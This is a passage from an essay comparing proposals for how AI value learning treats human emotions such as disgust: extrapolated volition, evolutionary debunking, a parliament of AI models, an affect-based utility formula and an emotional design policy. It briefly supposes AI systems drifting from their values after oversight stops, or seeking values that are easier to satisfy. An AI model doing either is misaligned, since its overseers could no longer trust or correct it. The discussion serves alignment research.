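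A developer could use Yudkowsky's idea of distance to decide which extrapolated wishes a system may act on. He distinguished wishes that a person would readily accept after a short explanation from those she would need years of education to accept and those she would find incomprehensible. The system could act on the first kind and ask about the rest. This wouldn't settle every case, since some real moral progress was probably incomprehensible to the people who needed it most. But someone who keeps a mistaken feeling can still change their mind later, whereas they may not be able to recover values that a system has removed.

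A system can also respect someone's values without acting on all of them. A kidney exchange that ignores a rater's racism changes what happens to the patients, which is arguably none of her business, and leaves her own views as they were. Changing her feelings would need a much stronger justification.

### Debunking arguments as filters and as weights

A developer might not want to discard a feeling completely. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) considers what evolutionary debunking arguments, which trace moral responses to natural selection, would mean for AI systems. These arguments are most obviously useful for filtering out discredited values, but by lowering people's confidence in one view, they can also change how much weight people give to several views or lead them to consider one they had dismissed.

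How much a debunking argument changes a decision depends on how one acts under moral uncertainty. Suppose developers think a practice is 60% likely to be wrong, mainly because it disgusts them, and a debunking argument lowers this to 40%. If they always act on the view they find most likely, they switch from forbidding the practice to allowing it. But if they weigh the possible mistakes, they might count allowing a wrong practice as twice as bad as forbidding a harmless one, say 10 against 5. At 40%, allowing the practice then has an expected loss of 4 and forbidding it has an expected loss of 3, so they still forbid it. Dale and Saad point out that such comparisons are difficult because different moral theories may have no common scale.

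They also warn about AI systems encountering debunking arguments themselves. If developers keep these arguments out of a system's training, it may come across one later and change its values after everyone has stopped checking. If they train it to respond to such arguments, it may learn the wrong lesson. A system that learns to reject prejudice against other species as a product of tribalism might reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. It might look for arguments for adopting values that are easier to satisfy. It might also notice that people shaped its own values for reasons that had little to do with moral truth.

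Dale and Saad conclude that it is better for a system to change its values too little than too much, because mishandling a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while handling one correctly wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. This is a good reason for caution with powerful systems, but it doesn't show that the feelings people start with are right. People who suffer because of an old prejudice would also suffer longer if the system were slow to change.

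### A parliament of AI systems

Dale and Saad's own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks. Power belongs to the parliament as a whole, which acts only when a large majority, or all, of its members agree. Developers can give the members different designs, training data or instructions, and can replace them if the parliament makes mistakes. In an older version of the idea, which Toby Ord and others developed for moral uncertainty, each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true.

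Dale and Saad give the example of a parliament made up of three copies of GPT-4, playing a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The researchers would show them invented evidence that evolution alone explains why people think premature death is bad. The members would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The researchers wouldn't tell them that the person was imaginary. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted no.

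The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. Suppose each of three members has a 10% chance of falling for a certain bad argument. All three will fall for it one time in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they always fall for the same arguments. Three copies of one model learned from the same text, so telling them to play different philosophers may not make their mistakes very different. Members with different designs and training data should do better, although most developers train on many of the same web pages.

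The parliament also relies on doing nothing being fairly safe. Dale and Saad accept that it isn't safe in fast situations such as driving on a motorway. It can also be unsafe in slower ones, because a parliament that can't agree will leave in place any cruelty a country already allows.

### The case for keeping affect

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, argue against filtering out affect, because an AI system whose goals ignore it might violate people's ethical intuitions. They draw on the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who rejects the idea that the brain has separate rational and emotional parts in conflict. On this view, affect is part of every moral judgment, including judgments that feel unemotional. They combine this with the cybernetic principle that "only variety can destroy variety", which means that a system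 needs at least as many different responses as there are kinds of problem it has to deal with.

Suppose a care home starts washing its residents with a hose. The water is warm, the residents are clean, and the home saves money. A system that scores only health and cost would rate this favorably, and someone who understood its scoring could find many more cases like it. Aliman and Kester want the score to depend on who is judging, the situation beforehand, the action and the result. A system that scored only the result couldn't distinguish a man who hides a diagnosis out of compassion from one who does it out of spite.

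They would combine people's scores like this:

U_total = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Each C is a group of related measurements, such as how distressed people are. Person n chooses a function f, which turns the measurements into a degree of desirability, and a weight w, which sets how much that group should count. Each person's weights add up to 1. People have to agree on what to measure and how to check the results, but not on the weights. Researchers might test the goals before using them by showing people films or virtual-reality scenes of possible futures and adding up how pleasant or unpleasant each viewer found them from moment to moment.

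Aliman and Kester make a strong case for including parties' feelings. The hose is wrong largely because it humiliates the residents, and a system that couldn't represent humiliation would miss this. Their case for including deciders' feelings is weaker, because predicting people's intuitions isn't the same as judging well. If a thousand people watch a film of an interracial wedding, and 900 find it slightly unpleasant (−1 each) while 100 enjoy it (+3 each), the total is −600. The society could avoid this by not measuring disgust or by ruling out such results by law, but both are forms of filtering.

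A more radical proposal is to align AI systems with people's evolved responses. Some writers on alignment would define human values as the moral and emotional tendencies that nearly all people share as a result of evolution, and use evolutionary psychology to identify them. Where people disagree, this definition provides no way to rank their values. Debunkers use facts about evolution to discredit a response, while supporters of this approach use the same facts to specify what an AI system should respect. They can do so consistently because they want to build a system that suits its users, not to discover moral truths.

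This definition would exclude some prejudices, since disgust at interracial marriage is far from universal, but it might include some bad tendencies, because favouring one's own group is very common. Supporters reply that people also evolved the ability to reflect on their values, and can see that tribalism is dangerous in a world with nuclear weapons. That is true, but someone still has to decide which evolved tendencies reflection should overrule. People most need guidance on disputed questions, such as the pig kidney, and these are also where the definition is least helpful.

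### Emotions that fit the machine

Designers can also influence emotional inputs before anyone has to filter them. *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo, 2025) proposes that artificial systems should arouse emotions that fit their real capacities and moral status, meaning how much they matter for their own sake. If a chatbot has no feelings, its design shouldn't lead people to grieve for it as they would for a friend, or to buy it luxury features with money their children need for dental care. Designers also shouldn't hide a system's ability to suffer, if it has one.

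One thought experiment describes a system with the inner life of an adult human, housed in a plain box. It desperately wants to live, but it can display only a message that deleting the program will cancel its tasks, and a choice between yes and no. Few people would kill a pleading child to raise their salary from $100,000 to $110,000, but many might press "yes" for the same raise. A design can also arouse the wrong kind of emotion. For example, a company could build an assistant that longs for rest but sounds delighted to work 168 hours a week.

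The policy matters for value learning because users' feelings about a system can become part of its training data. Someone who pities a chatbot may rate its answers generously. A developer could try to correct the ratings later, but it would be simpler not to arouse pity without good reason.

The main difficulty, which Schwitzgebel and Sebo recognise, is that experts disagree about whether any AI system could have feelings, so nobody knows exactly which emotions towards one would be appropriate. A company that sells companionship also has a financial reason to decide that deep attachment is appropriate. The policy covers only feelings about the system, so it wouldn't help with a rater who is disgusted by the practice she is judging.

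### One feeling, three results

These proposals are easier to compare using a single case. Suppose a town is deciding whether to let funeral homes turn bodies into compost. Most residents find this disgusting. Assume that it is harmless because the compost is safe and funeral homes would compost only the bodies of people who had asked for it and whose relatives didn't mind.

Using the kidney study's method, researchers would first ask residents what a funeral policy should take into account. If residents said safety, cost and the dead person's wishes, raters would compare funerals described only in those terms. The raters wouldn't know that any funeral involved composting, so disgust couldn't affect their ratings, and composting would probably rate well. But residents might also say "respect for the body". The researchers would then have to describe how respectful composting is, and disgust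 could affect both that description and the ratings.

The artificial adviser would give residents different advice depending on the values they entered. It would advise a woman who entered personal freedom as her main value to support composting, even if it made her queasy, and a man who entered the sanctity of the dead to oppose it. His disgust wouldn't count directly, but it might be why he entered that value. The experts' filters would probably allow both values.

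In the parliament, somebody might argue that disgust at corpses evolved to protect people from infection, and that these bodies pose no such danger. The utilitarian member might accept this argument and the common-sense member might not. Without agreement, the parliament would leave the legal status of composting unchanged.

So the same disgust could have almost no influence, be treated as one man's principle, or help preserve whatever rule the town happened to have. The kidney method comes closest to the right result here, but partly because the practice is harmless. If residents were disgusted because a funeral home was secretly mixing up the bodies, and nobody had thought to list honesty, hiding the details would also hide the wrongdoing.

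### What researchers have tested

Only the kidney study reports experimental results. Freedman and colleagues collected people's judgments, turned them into scores and used the scores to change who got a kidney in a simulation. They didn't measure what raters felt or compare their raters with a group who had seen each patient's race, so they can't say how much bias the restriction removed.

Some of the other proposals exist in part. Giubilini and Savulescu mention an app that finds restaurants with vegetarian or humanely raised food, which does a small part of the adviser's job. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, but that doesn't show how the constitution's advice about intuitions affects Claude's judgments. Coherent extrapolated volition, the selection of raters by their traits, the parliament, Aliman and Kester's formula and the emotional design policy are still only proposals.

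Several of these proposals would be easy to try. Researchers could present the same chatbot with a friendly face or in a plain text window, and measure whether users rated identical answers differently. They could also run Dale and Saad's vote in an afternoon, though its example is probably too easy a test. A single model would most likely refuse to kill someone for a bigger budget, so a refusal by the parliament would show little. A better test would use arguments that sway single models, and count how often the parliament rejects them.
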